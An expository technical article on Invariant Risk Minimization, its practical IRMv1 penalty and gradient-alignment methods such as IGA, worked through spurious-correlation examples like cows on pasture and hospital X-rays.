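# Invariant Risk Minimization and gradient-based methods for domain generalization

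## Why a model trained on several environments can fail in a new one

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is a method for training models that are meant to keep working on data collected under new conditions. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) for problems where the training data come from several known sources, such as different hospitals or countries. The method belongs to domain generalization, the branch of machine learning that tries to predict well on data from sources not used in training. Other methods in that branch compare the gradients of the loss (the directions in which training pushes a model's parameters) between sources, and researchers often describe them as having the same aim.

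Both families of methods are meant to correct a failure of ordinary training, usually illustrated by a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are photographed in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones. It will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For cows on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For two pictures taken by the sea, its top five labels included water and beach but no cow. They measured the effect more systematically with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A network trained on ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of animal images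 from those locations and 41.04% from nine new ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so scenery is part of the problem. But the error at new locations was still more than twice as high, so scenery may not explain the whole gap.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third. Pneumonia was common in one training system (34.2% of X-rays) and rare in the other (1.2%), and a separate network could identify which system an X-ray came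 from with over 99.9% accuracy, using only the image. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers resampled the data so that both training systems had the same rate of pneumonia, the drop at the third system disappeared. The third system had only 39 positive cases, so its AUC is imprecise, but the resampling result strongly suggests that the original network relied on differences between the training systems to predict pneumonia.

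The problem persists in larger models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 public models trained on images paired with text and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. CounterAnimal, a test in current use, shows 45 kinds of animal on common and uncommon backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used family of such models, performs significantly worse on the uncommon ones. It is less clear how much of that drop is due to the background, because *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that for some CLIP models the gap of about 6% to 10% hardly changed when a procedure isolated the animal first.

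### Environments, risk and the worst case

An *environment* $e$ is one of several data distributions over the same inputs $X$ and labels $Y$: the photographs from one country, say, or the X-rays from one hospital. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in an environment is its expected loss there,

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared error. The *pooled risk* is the average of $R_e$ over the training environments. Ordinary training mixes all the training data together and minimizes the average loss on the mixture, a procedure that goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM).

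An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment, as the shape of a cow presumably does. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. Data from a single environment isn't enough to tell the two apart. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The difference is evidence that pasture is a spurious feature, but shuffling the two sets together hides it by leaving only the combined percentage (85% if the sets are equally large). Arjovsky and colleagues emphasize this problem because shuffling is standard practice.

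Their target is the worst case over all environments, including those that nobody has observed:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R_e(f).$$

OOD stands for out-of-distribution. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a reason for taking a maximum here instead of an average: an average needs a distribution over environments, and common datasets have only three or four training environments, far too few to represent one. The drawback is that the result now depends on what $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains. If it contained environments where cows had the shape of camels, no predictor could do well, so something has to stay fixed across environments.

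### An example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues use a little causal vocabulary to say what stays fixed. A *structural equation* states how a variable arises from its causes and some random noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others as they were. Their first example has three equations:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

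$X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every environment that results from changing the equations of $X_1$ and $X_2$ and varying the noise of $Y$ within a finite range, as long as the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ stays the same. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

Least-squares regression in each environment, with unlimited data, gives the following coefficients and errors.

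| Inputs used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error, σ² = 10 | Mean squared error, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The last row is easiest to understand by treating the inputs as two noisy readings of $Y$. The reading $X_1$ is off by noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $X_2$ by noise of variance 1. Least squares weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, so $X_1$ gets $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ gets $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights depend on $\sigma^2$, and therefore on the environment. The coefficient of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone does not. (Predicting zero every time is also invariant, and useless, so invariance cannot be the only requirement.)

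On the training data the invariant rule looks terrible. Its squared error is 10 and 20, where the regression on both inputs stays below 1. What it buys is safety under intervention. Think of $Y$ as a patient's temperature and $X_2$ as the reading of a thermometer: the reading is an excellent predictor until the thermometer breaks. If an intervention fixes $X_2$ at a constant $c$, a rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ has risk

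$$\sigma^2\left(1 + (1-a)^2\right) + b^2c^2.$$

With $c = 10^6$, an intervention that Arjovsky and colleagues mention, the rule (0.091, 0.909) has a squared error of about 830 billion, while the rule (1, 0) still has an error of $\sigma^2$. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, any rule with $b \neq 0$ has infinite worst-case risk. Large interventions on $X_1$ also make the risk infinite for the remaining rules with $a \neq 1$, so (1, 0) is the only linear rule with a finite $R^{\mathrm{OOD}}$.

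The invariant rule can do better even when the change is milder than a broken thermometer that reads a million. If $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.1 and all the equations stay the same, the rule (0.091, 0.909) has risk 0.83 and the invariant rule has risk 0.1. Once $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 0.83, the rule (0.091, 0.909) has the lower risk, as long as the equation for $X_2$ holds. Using $X_2$ is therefore better for anyone who expects to meet only such environments, and the case for the invariant rule depends on caring about performance in other environments.

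### Why four existing methods miss the invariant rule

ERM misses the invariant rule because using $X_2$ lowers the pooled risk. All the variances and covariances in the example are linear in $\sigma^2$, so an equal mixture of the two environments gives the same regression as a single environment with $\sigma^2 = 15$. The coefficients are 0.0625 and 0.9375, and the pooled risk is 0.94, against 15 for the invariant rule. With more data from the same two environments, ERM would only estimate these coefficients more precisely.

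That account depends on $X_1$ being a poor predictor, so it does not explain why classifiers trained by ERM use the pasture to recognize cows. A cow's shape is enough to identify it, and a classifier could ignore the pasture without increasing its training error. Nagarajan and colleagues studied this easier case. In its simplest form, the invariant feature equals the label and the spurious one takes two values, so the data occupy four points in a plane, and the classifier that separates the classes with the widest margin uses the invariant feature alone. They also tested handwritten digits with an added background feature, arranged so that a linear rule could separate the classes perfectly. Accuracy under a reversed background still fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation in training. They attribute the failure to two kinds of skew that a spurious correlation creates, one in the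 geometry of the data and one in the unequal numbers of typical and atypical examples. Example 1 therefore gives a sufficient reason for ERM to fail, but there are others.

*Robust* or *worst-case training* sounds closer to the target. It minimizes the largest value of $R_e(f) - r_e$ over the training environments, where $r_e$ is a baseline that stops a noisy environment from dominating. As long as the equation of $X_2$ holds, the risk of a rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

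$$\sigma^2\left[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\right] + b^2,$$

which grows with $\sigma^2$. Without baselines, the environment with $\sigma^2 = 20$ is always the worst, and the solution is simply its own regression, (0.048, 0.952). This puts even more weight on $X_2$ than ERM does. If one takes the variance of $Y$ as the baseline, a choice from earlier statistical work, the other environment becomes the binding one and the solution moves to (0.091, 0.909). Arjovsky and colleagues prove the general point: under standard regularity conditions, a solution of the robust problem is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks. Every such weighting here acts like a noise level between 10 and 20. Robust training protects against mixtures of the environments it has seen, and the broken thermometer is not among them.

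Methods that *match feature distributions* come from the neighbouring field of domain adaptation, where the learner also has unlabelled data from the target environment. They look for a representation $\Phi(X)$ with the same distribution in every environment and train a classifier on top of it. In the example, this requirement excludes $X_1$, the one feature worth keeping, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. No nonzero linear feature $aX_1 + bX_2$ meets the requirement either, because its variance is $\sigma^2[(a+b)^2 + b^2] + b^2$, which depends on $\sigma^2$ unless $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

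Requiring features to have the same distribution in every environment does harm whenever the proportions of the labels shift. Suppose that half the examples are positive in one environment and nine tenths in another. Matched features force the classifier to label the same share positive in both. If that share is one half, at most 60% of its answers in the second environment can be right, namely the 50% it labels positive and the 10% that are negative. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the maximum at 20%, which seems to be a mistake, but their point stands.) The relation between feature and label has to stay constant, but the distribution of the feature can change.

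*Invariant causal prediction*, from which IRM descends, looks for a relation that stays constant across environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, designed it to find the direct causes of a variable, for example among the activities of genes. For every subset of the input variables, the procedure tests whether a single regression fits all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (the errors that remain). It returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass. If some set of causes satisfies the assumptions, the result contains only true causes with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%.

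The method assumes that the noise of $Y$ is the same in every environment, but in Example 1 it changes along with the variance of $X_1$. The residual variance after regressing on $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects $\{X_1\}$, which is the right set. With enough data it also rejects every other set, as the errors in the table show, and the method returns nothing. If the environments had differed only in the variance of $X_1$, both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ would have passed, and the method would have correctly returned $X_1$, the variable they share. Peters and colleagues foresaw that the method could return nothing and consider this safe because an empty answer contains no false causes, but it also provides no predictor.

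With less data, the result could be worse. A hundred observations from each environment would be enough to detect the difference between 10 and 20, but probably not between 0.952 and 0.976. The test would then discard $X_1$ and keep $X_2$, which is an effect of $Y$. Peters and colleagues describe a variant that tolerates a changed mechanism for $Y$ in a few of the environments, but with only two environments, setting one aside leaves nothing to compare the other with.

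Testing every subset also scales poorly, since $p$ inputs have $2^p$ subsets. The inputs must be variables that could plausibly be causes, which single pixels are not. IRM still looks for a relation that holds across environments, but it does so in a learned representation and drops the condition on the residuals. It instead requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, however large the remaining error. The regression on $X_1$ meets this requirement, with a coefficient of 1 at both noise levels.

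## The IRM objective and its practical version, IRMv1

IRM treats a predictor as two parts: a *representation* $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a *classifier* $w$, which predicts the label from those features. (The last layer of a regression counts as a classifier too.) By the definition that Arjovsky and colleagues give, $\Phi$ elicits an *invariant predictor* $w \circ \Phi$ across a set of environments if a single $w$ is optimal in all of them:

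$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

The minimum is over classifiers that receive only the features $\Phi(X)$. The regression on $X_1$ in Example 1 therefore satisfies the constraint despite its large errors, because no other function of $X_1$ does better.

For the squared error and for cross-entropy (the standard classification loss, which penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability), the definition comes down to a statement about averages. Among examples that share a feature value $h$, the best possible prediction is their average label or, with labels 0 and 1, the share of them with label 1. One classifier can be optimal in two environments $e$ and $e'$ only if they agree on that average,

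$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h],$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove the equivalence and stress that it needs $w$ to range over all functions of the features. Feature values that occur in only one environment impose no condition, because $w$ can adapt to that environment there. In the extreme case, a representation under which two environments have no feature value in common passes automatically.

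Suppose that half the pictures in each country show cows and half show camels. In the first country, 80% of the cows and 20% of the camels stand on pasture; in the second, 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels do. If $\Phi$ encodes only the background, a green picture shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so no single $w$ is optimal in both and $\Phi$ fails the condition. This test works only with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, because a classifier that only had to name the more likely animal would answer "cow" for a green picture in both countries.

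### The two-level problem

IRM asks for the most accurate of the invariant predictors:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The objective is the ordinary training error. It disposes of useless invariant rules, such as predicting zero every time, whenever a better one exists.

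The IRM objective is hard to optimize because every constraint contains its own minimization. Checking one candidate $\Phi$ exactly requires finding the best classifier on top of it in each environment, and any change to $\Phi$ changes all of these inner problems. Training a neural network takes many thousands of small steps, so solving the inner problems again at each step would require a lot of computation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive IRMv1, a substitute that requires less computation.

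### From a constraint to a penalty

They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty,

$$\sum_{e} \left[ R_e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e) \right],$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$ and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the price of a violation. To find a good $\mathbb{D}$, they take the case of a linear $w$ and the squared error. The optimal classifier in environment $e$ then has a formula,

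$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\right],$$

and the obvious penalty is the squared distance $\mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}} = \|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$.

This penalty fails on Example 1. Let the representation be $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, so that $c$ controls how much of the spurious feature gets through, and let $w = (1, 0)$. The right answer is $c = 0$. For any other $c$, the best classifier puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the first feature and $\sigma^2/((\sigma^2+1)c)$ on the second, because it has to undo the scaling by $c$. The penalty is therefore

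$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}} = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

The penalty grows without limit as $c$ shrinks towards zero, but it is zero at $c = 0$, the right answer. An optimizer that follows the slope would therefore move away from that answer. Arjovsky and colleagues add that the penalty approaches zero for large $c$, which would reward heavy use of $X_2$. By the formula above, only the second term vanishes, and the penalty levels off at 0.83 when $\sigma^2 = 10$. The slope still points the wrong way. In their test, heavily regularizing the inner regression did not fix the problem.

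The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying through by the matrix removes it and leaves the *normal equations*, the linear equations that a least-squares solution must satisfy. The new penalty measures how badly $w$ violates them:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\right] \right\|^2.$$

This penalty is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $\sigma^4c^2$, a parabola with its lowest point at $c = 0$. The two penalties compare as follows for $\sigma^2 = 10$.

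| c | Distance penalty | Normal-equation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

The expression inside the norm is also half the gradient of the mean squared error with respect to $w$. So $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ is a squared gradient norm, up to a constant factor, which later lets the method handle other losses.

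### Why the classifier has to stay fixed

If training can adjust both the features and $w$, it can still shrink the penalty without making the predictor more invariant. Multiplying all the features by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by the same number leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged, but shrinks both terms inside $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ by the factor $\gamma$ and the penalty by $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the penalty falls to a ten-thousandth of its original value.

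The same freedom suggests the repair. For any invertible map $\Psi$,

$$w \circ \Phi = (w \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ \Phi),$$

so a change of representation can turn any nonzero linear classifier into any other. Nothing is lost by choosing one fixed vector $\tilde w$ in advance and searching only for representations on which $\tilde w$ is optimal everywhere. Shrinking the features now changes the predictions as well, and the risk term registers the change.

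If any nonzero vector can serve as the classifier, we can choose $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. Then only the first feature affects the prediction, so the representation needs only one output, with the number 1 as its classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues use a theorem about linear predictors to justify the seemingly odd use of multiplication by 1 as a test of invariance.

### Theorem 4: when a linear predictor is invariant

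A linear predictor assigns to an input $x$ the value $v \cdot x$, where $v$ is a vector of $d$ coefficients. If the representation is also linear, it is a matrix $\Phi$, and the predictor decomposes as $v = \Phi^\top w$. Theorem 4 assumes that each $R_e$ is convex and differentiable as a function of $v$. A decomposition in which $w$ is optimal in every environment then exists if and only if

$$v \cdot \nabla R_e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

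If $w$ is optimal, the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ vanishes, so $\Phi \nabla R_e(v) = 0$ and $v \cdot \nabla R_e(v) = w^\top \Phi \nabla R_e(v) = 0$. For the converse, suppose that $v$ is orthogonal to all the gradients. We can choose a matrix $\Phi$ whose null space contains all these gradients and is orthogonal to $v$. Then $v = \Phi^\top w$ for some $w$, and the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero in every environment, so $w$ is optimal by convexity.

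The gradient $\nabla R_e(v)$ points in the direction in which the risk rises fastest. The theorem requires only that it have no component along $v$, so it can be nonzero and can differ between environments. At the invariant rule $v = (1, 0)$ of Example 1, the gradients are $(0, -20)$ and $(0, -40)$, both orthogonal to $v$. They are large because putting some weight on $X_2$ would lower the error in both environments. IRM should find a representation that maps both gradients to zero and therefore discards $X_2$.

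The condition also explains the number 1. By the chain rule,

$$\left.\frac{d}{dw} R_e(w v)\right|_{w=1} = v \cdot \nabla R_e(v),$$

so $v$ is an invariant linear predictor exactly when no environment could reduce its risk by multiplying all the predictions by a constant. For the squared error, this means that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, in the sense that $\mathbb{E}[(f(X^e) - Y^e)f(X^e)] = 0$.

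Kamath and colleagues extend the result to arbitrary, non-linear representations. For the squared and the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes), they show that a scalar classifier admits the same predictors as a linear classifier on any number of features. Both classifiers admit every predictor that is invariant in the full sense, but they may admit others.

### Intersecting ellipses

With the squared error, each condition $v \cdot \nabla R_e(v) = 0$ is a quadratic equation in the coefficients, and its solutions form an ellipsoid. In Example 1, with coefficients $a$ for $X_1$ and $b$ for $X_2$, the equation is

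$$\sigma^2\left[(a+b)^2 + b^2 - a - 2b\right] + b^2 = 0.$$

Each noise level gives its own ellipse, which passes through the coefficients of all four regressions in that environment: $(0,0)$ with no inputs, $(1,0)$ with $X_1$ alone, and the coefficients of the two regressions that use $X_2$, which differ between the environments. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket must be zero at any common point. Then $b = 0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1, so two environments are enough to leave only the invariant rule and the trivial one.

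The trivial solution $v = 0$ lies on every such ellipsoid because multiplying zero by a constant leaves it zero. Only the risk term discourages this solution, since the two risks add up to 60 at $(0,0)$ and to 30 at $(1,0)$.

Two isolated solutions make the problem non-convex. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, the squared derivatives of the two environments add up to 0 at each end and to 125 in the middle, and a convex function cannot rise between two zeros. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore warn that the result depends on where training starts. Kamath and colleagues found that standard optimizers sometimes stopped at local minima of IRMv1 even with only two binary inputs, so they computed the stationary points directly.

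Each environment contributes one equation, so two environments and three inputs generally leave a curve of solutions. The paper's generalization theorem addresses how many environments are needed to rule out the wrong solutions.

### The algorithm as run

The last step of the derivation replaces the normal equations with the gradient itself, which exists for any differentiable loss:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

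This is IRMv1. $\Phi$ is now the entire predictor, usually a neural network, and $w$ is a dummy variable fixed at 1 and used only to take a gradient. If the network has several outputs, $w$ multiplies them all. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes IRMv1 as one of the best-known approximations of IRM and lists several later methods that build on its penalty.

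In classification, $w$ multiplies the scores that the network converts into probabilities, so a larger $w$ makes every prediction more confident. The penalty is positive if some environment would have a lower risk with more or less confidence. A background classifier trained on the pooled pictures of cows and camels gives the more likely animal a probability of 0.85. That is too high for the first country, where the correct probability is 0.8, and too low for the second, where it is 0.9. The derivatives of the two risks with respect to $w$ are about 0.087 and −0.087. They cancel in pooled training, but IRMv1 squares each one before adding, so both contribute to the penalty. The squares are only about 0.0075 each, so $\lambda$ may have to be large.

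#### Estimating the penalty from minibatches

Neural networks train on *minibatches*, small random samples of the data, and squaring an average over a small sample gives a biased result. If $\hat g$ is the average derivative over $b$ examples, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{b},$$

and the second term has nothing to do with invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid it by drawing two independent minibatches from the same environment and multiplying their gradients. The noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, so the expected product is $(\mathbb{E}[g])^2$. In their sample code, they shuffle the data of an environment and multiply the mean gradient of the even-numbered examples by that of the odd-numbered ones. Marr Lab's *Trainer IRM*, a page of documentation for the software library DomainLab, recommends the same split of one minibatch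 into two.

In Example 1, the correction changes which rule receives the lower penalty. With 100 examples per environment, the naive estimate, which squares the minibatch gradient, gives a total penalty that averages 20 at the invariant rule, where the true value is 0, and 2.9 at the ERM solution, where the true value is 0.69. It penalizes the invariant rule more heavily than the spurious one because the invariant rule's larger prediction errors make its gradients noisier. The product of the gradients from two halves of the minibatch is right on average in both cases, but it is still very noisy. At the invariant rule, halves of 50 examples give products with a standard deviation of 8 in one environment and 32 in the other. Training has to average this noise out over many steps or use much larger batches.

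#### The role of λ

At $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ERM. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, it approaches the problem with a hard constraint on the scalar classifier. In Example 1, with unlimited data, the best rule's weight on $X_2$ falls slowly, from 0.94 at $\lambda = 0$ to about 0.24 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and about 0.06 at $\lambda = 100{,}000$. Any remaining weight is too much by the example's worst-case standard. Convergence is slow because the two ellipses touch at $(1,0)$ without crossing, so moving a little way along them lowers the risk while hardly violating either condition.

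Arjovsky and colleagues use a very large value in their sample code, where they multiply the risk by 0.00001 and leave the penalty as it is, which amounts to $\lambda = 100{,}000$. But large values make training harder. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) works out the gradient of the objective for a linear classifier, the logistic loss and a single example. It equals the ordinary gradient times a coefficient that depends on $\lambda$ and on how well the model already classifies the example. If $z$ is the network's score, counted as positive when it favours the correct label, the coefficient is

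$$1 - 2\lambda z\,s(-z)\left(1 - z\,s(z)\right), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.8, the coefficient is negative for some examples that the model classifies correctly by a small margin. Training then pushes their scores back down, and can alternate between descent and ascent on the same example. The real penalty squares an average over all examples in the environment, so other examples can offset this effect, but the calculation shows how the penalty can work against learning to classify.

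Programmers seem to have run into this difficulty early. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation, included a request for settings that would make training stable. Its programmer later found that the original authors' code keeps the penalty at zero for a few iterations before jumping to its high value, and concluded that the important thing is to begin with ordinary training. The geometry supports this advice, because an untrained network with outputs near zero is already close to the trivial solution, and a large penalty from the first step could easily keep it there.

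Finite data are another reason not to make $\lambda$ as large as possible. Correlations in a sample differ slightly from their true values, so probably no useful predictor satisfies all the constraints exactly. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments. One binary input disagrees with the label 25% of the time in all three, while a second disagrees 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the environment. With these exact rates, the hard constraint leads to the invariant predictor. When they shifted the rates by half a percentage point or less to imitate sampling error, the constrained problem returned the trivial zero predictor. A finite $\lambda$ tolerates small violations, and they suggest that it should grow with the amount of data at a suitable rate, but they report that there was no principled way to choose it. Training error is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, so it can't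 guide the choice, and the environments that matter are by definition absent from the training data.

### Non-linear classifiers

The derivation assumed a linear classifier. At first sight this costs nothing, because a flexible enough network can absorb any non-linear classifier into $\Phi$ and leave the number 1 on top. Every invariant predictor therefore has a penalty of zero. The converse fails, however, as Arjovsky and colleagues show with the representation $\Phi_0(x) = 0$, which maps every input to zero. Every linear classifier on top of it predicts zero, so all of them are equally good and the penalty vanishes. If the average label is not zero, this *null predictor* isn't invariant in the sense of the definition, since even a constant would do better and a general function of the features can be a constant. (In Example 1 the average label is zero, so there the null predictor is invariant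 after all.)

Arjovsky and colleagues reply that the risk term would discard the null predictor. More generally, they expect minimizing the risk to drive $\Phi$ towards representations on which the fixed classifier is optimal among all classifiers, including non-linear ones. This is plausible for a predictor as poor as the null predictor, but they do not prove it for predictors with low training error and zero penalty. Kamath and colleagues later built their main counterexample from such predictors.

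Directly requiring optimality among non-linear classifiers would close the gap, but the gradient penalty cannot enforce it. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), calls a penalty *$\mathcal{W}$-invariant* if a value of zero guarantees that $w$ is optimal among all classifiers in a family $\mathcal{W}$. The IRMv1 penalty has this property for linear classifiers because the squared error and cross-entropy are convex in $w$, so a zero gradient means a minimum. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) likewise requires the inner problems to be convex for the penalty to be used. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains neural networks, the risk is generally not convex in their parameters, and a zero gradient may only indicate a saddle point. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) instead keeps an inner optimization, in which the model's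 parameters adapt to the training environments.

In the original paper, Arjovsky and colleagues leave three questions open: whether there are non-invariant predictors that neither the risk nor the penalty would discard, what one would gain by enforcing invariance over larger families of classifiers, and how to construct penalties that do so. In his thesis, Arjovsky calls constructing such penalties "a completely open research problem".

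## Methods that compare gradients across environments

IRMv1 takes a gradient with respect to a dummy number at the end of the network, and its penalty pushes that gradient towards zero in every environment. Another family of methods uses the gradients of the network's own parameters $\theta$ and pushes the environments towards agreement on them. Write $g_e = \nabla_\theta R_e(\theta)$ for the gradient of the risk in environment $e$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on environment $A$ changes the risk in environment $B$ by approximately

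$$R_B(\theta - \eta g_A) - R_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

If the *gradient inner product* $g_A \cdot g_B$ is positive, the step helps in both environments, and the network is probably learning something they share.

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, illustrate the idea with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner marked the solutions with red arrows in one book and wrote them by hand in the other. A reader can solve every puzzle in both books by following these marks, but only learning to play chess would also help with a third book. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so a direction that helps with only one book stays in the update. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR and look for a method closer to a logical AND.

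In the chess book example, each environment has its own shortcut. The pasture behind the cows is a harder case because it predicts the label in both countries. Early in training, relying more on the pasture lowers the risk in both countries, and the gradients conflict only once the classifier already relies on it.

Example 1 has the same difficulty because $X_2$ is useful at both noise levels. The table lists the gradients in this example for four rules, along with the *between-environment gradient variance*, which is the mean squared distance of the environments' gradients from their average.

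| Weights on X₁ and X₂ | Gradient, σ² = 10 | Gradient, σ² = 20 | Gradient variance | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), always zero | (−20, −40) | (−40, −80) | 500 | 4,000 |
| (1, 0), invariant | (0, −20) | (0, −40) | 100 | 800 |
| (0.0625, 0.9375), ERM | (0, 0.625) | (0, −0.625) | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| (0, 1), spurious | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 |

The variance is much higher at the invariant rule than at the ERM solution, and it is zero at the rule that uses only the spurious feature. The inner product is also higher at the invariant rule than at the ERM solution, but it is even higher at the rule that always predicts zero, because the inner product grows with the length of the gradients. Neither quantity identifies the invariant rule on its own, so a method's performance depends heavily on how it combines the quantity with the risk.

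### IGA: penalizing the gradient variance

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, propose Inter-environment Gradient Alignment (IGA). They look for a feature that carries as much information about the label as possible, on condition that the distribution of the label given the feature is the same in every environment. To make this trainable, they represent the predictor for environment $e$ by the network after one gradient step on that environment, $\theta - \alpha g_e$. One step along the average gradient $\bar g$ gives the shared predictor. The two predictors agree if the gradients agree, and their average divergence comes to roughly $\alpha$ times the gradient variance. The objective for $n$ environments is

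$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_e R_e(\theta - \alpha \bar g) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_e \|g_e - \bar g\|^2.$$

At each iteration, the algorithm computes the gradient of the risk in each environment, evaluates the risk after a provisional step along the average gradient, adds the penalty, and differentiates the sum. This requires second derivatives because the penalty contains gradients.

The provisional step is necessary in Koyama and Yamaguchi's linear example. In that example, $X_1$ is standard normal noise, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is $eY$ plus noise, where the number $e$ changes between environments. The gradient variance is zero only at the weights (2, 0), which ignore $X_2$ but double the correct weight on $X_1$. The gradient there is (2, 0) in every environment, so the provisional step moves the weights to $(2 - 2\alpha, 0)$, and $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the invariant rule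 (1, 0). *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) presents IGA without this step, as the summed risks plus $\lambda$ times the gradient variance. In the linear example, that version approaches (2, 0) as $\lambda$ grows, where the squared error is 2, no better than always predicting zero.

In Example 1 the provisional step doesn't help. A large penalty leads to (0, 1), and the gradient there only changes the weight on $X_2$. The theory behind IGA excludes this case, because it assumes that the whole distribution of $Y$ given the invariant feature stays constant, and in Example 1 the noise of $Y$ varies. Koyama and Yamaguchi left two problems out of their tests for this reason. Where the theory applies, they show that the IGA objective approximately bounds the risk on mixtures of the training environments, including mixtures with slightly negative weights.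 This covers slightly more mixtures than robust training does, but not a change as large as a broken thermometer.

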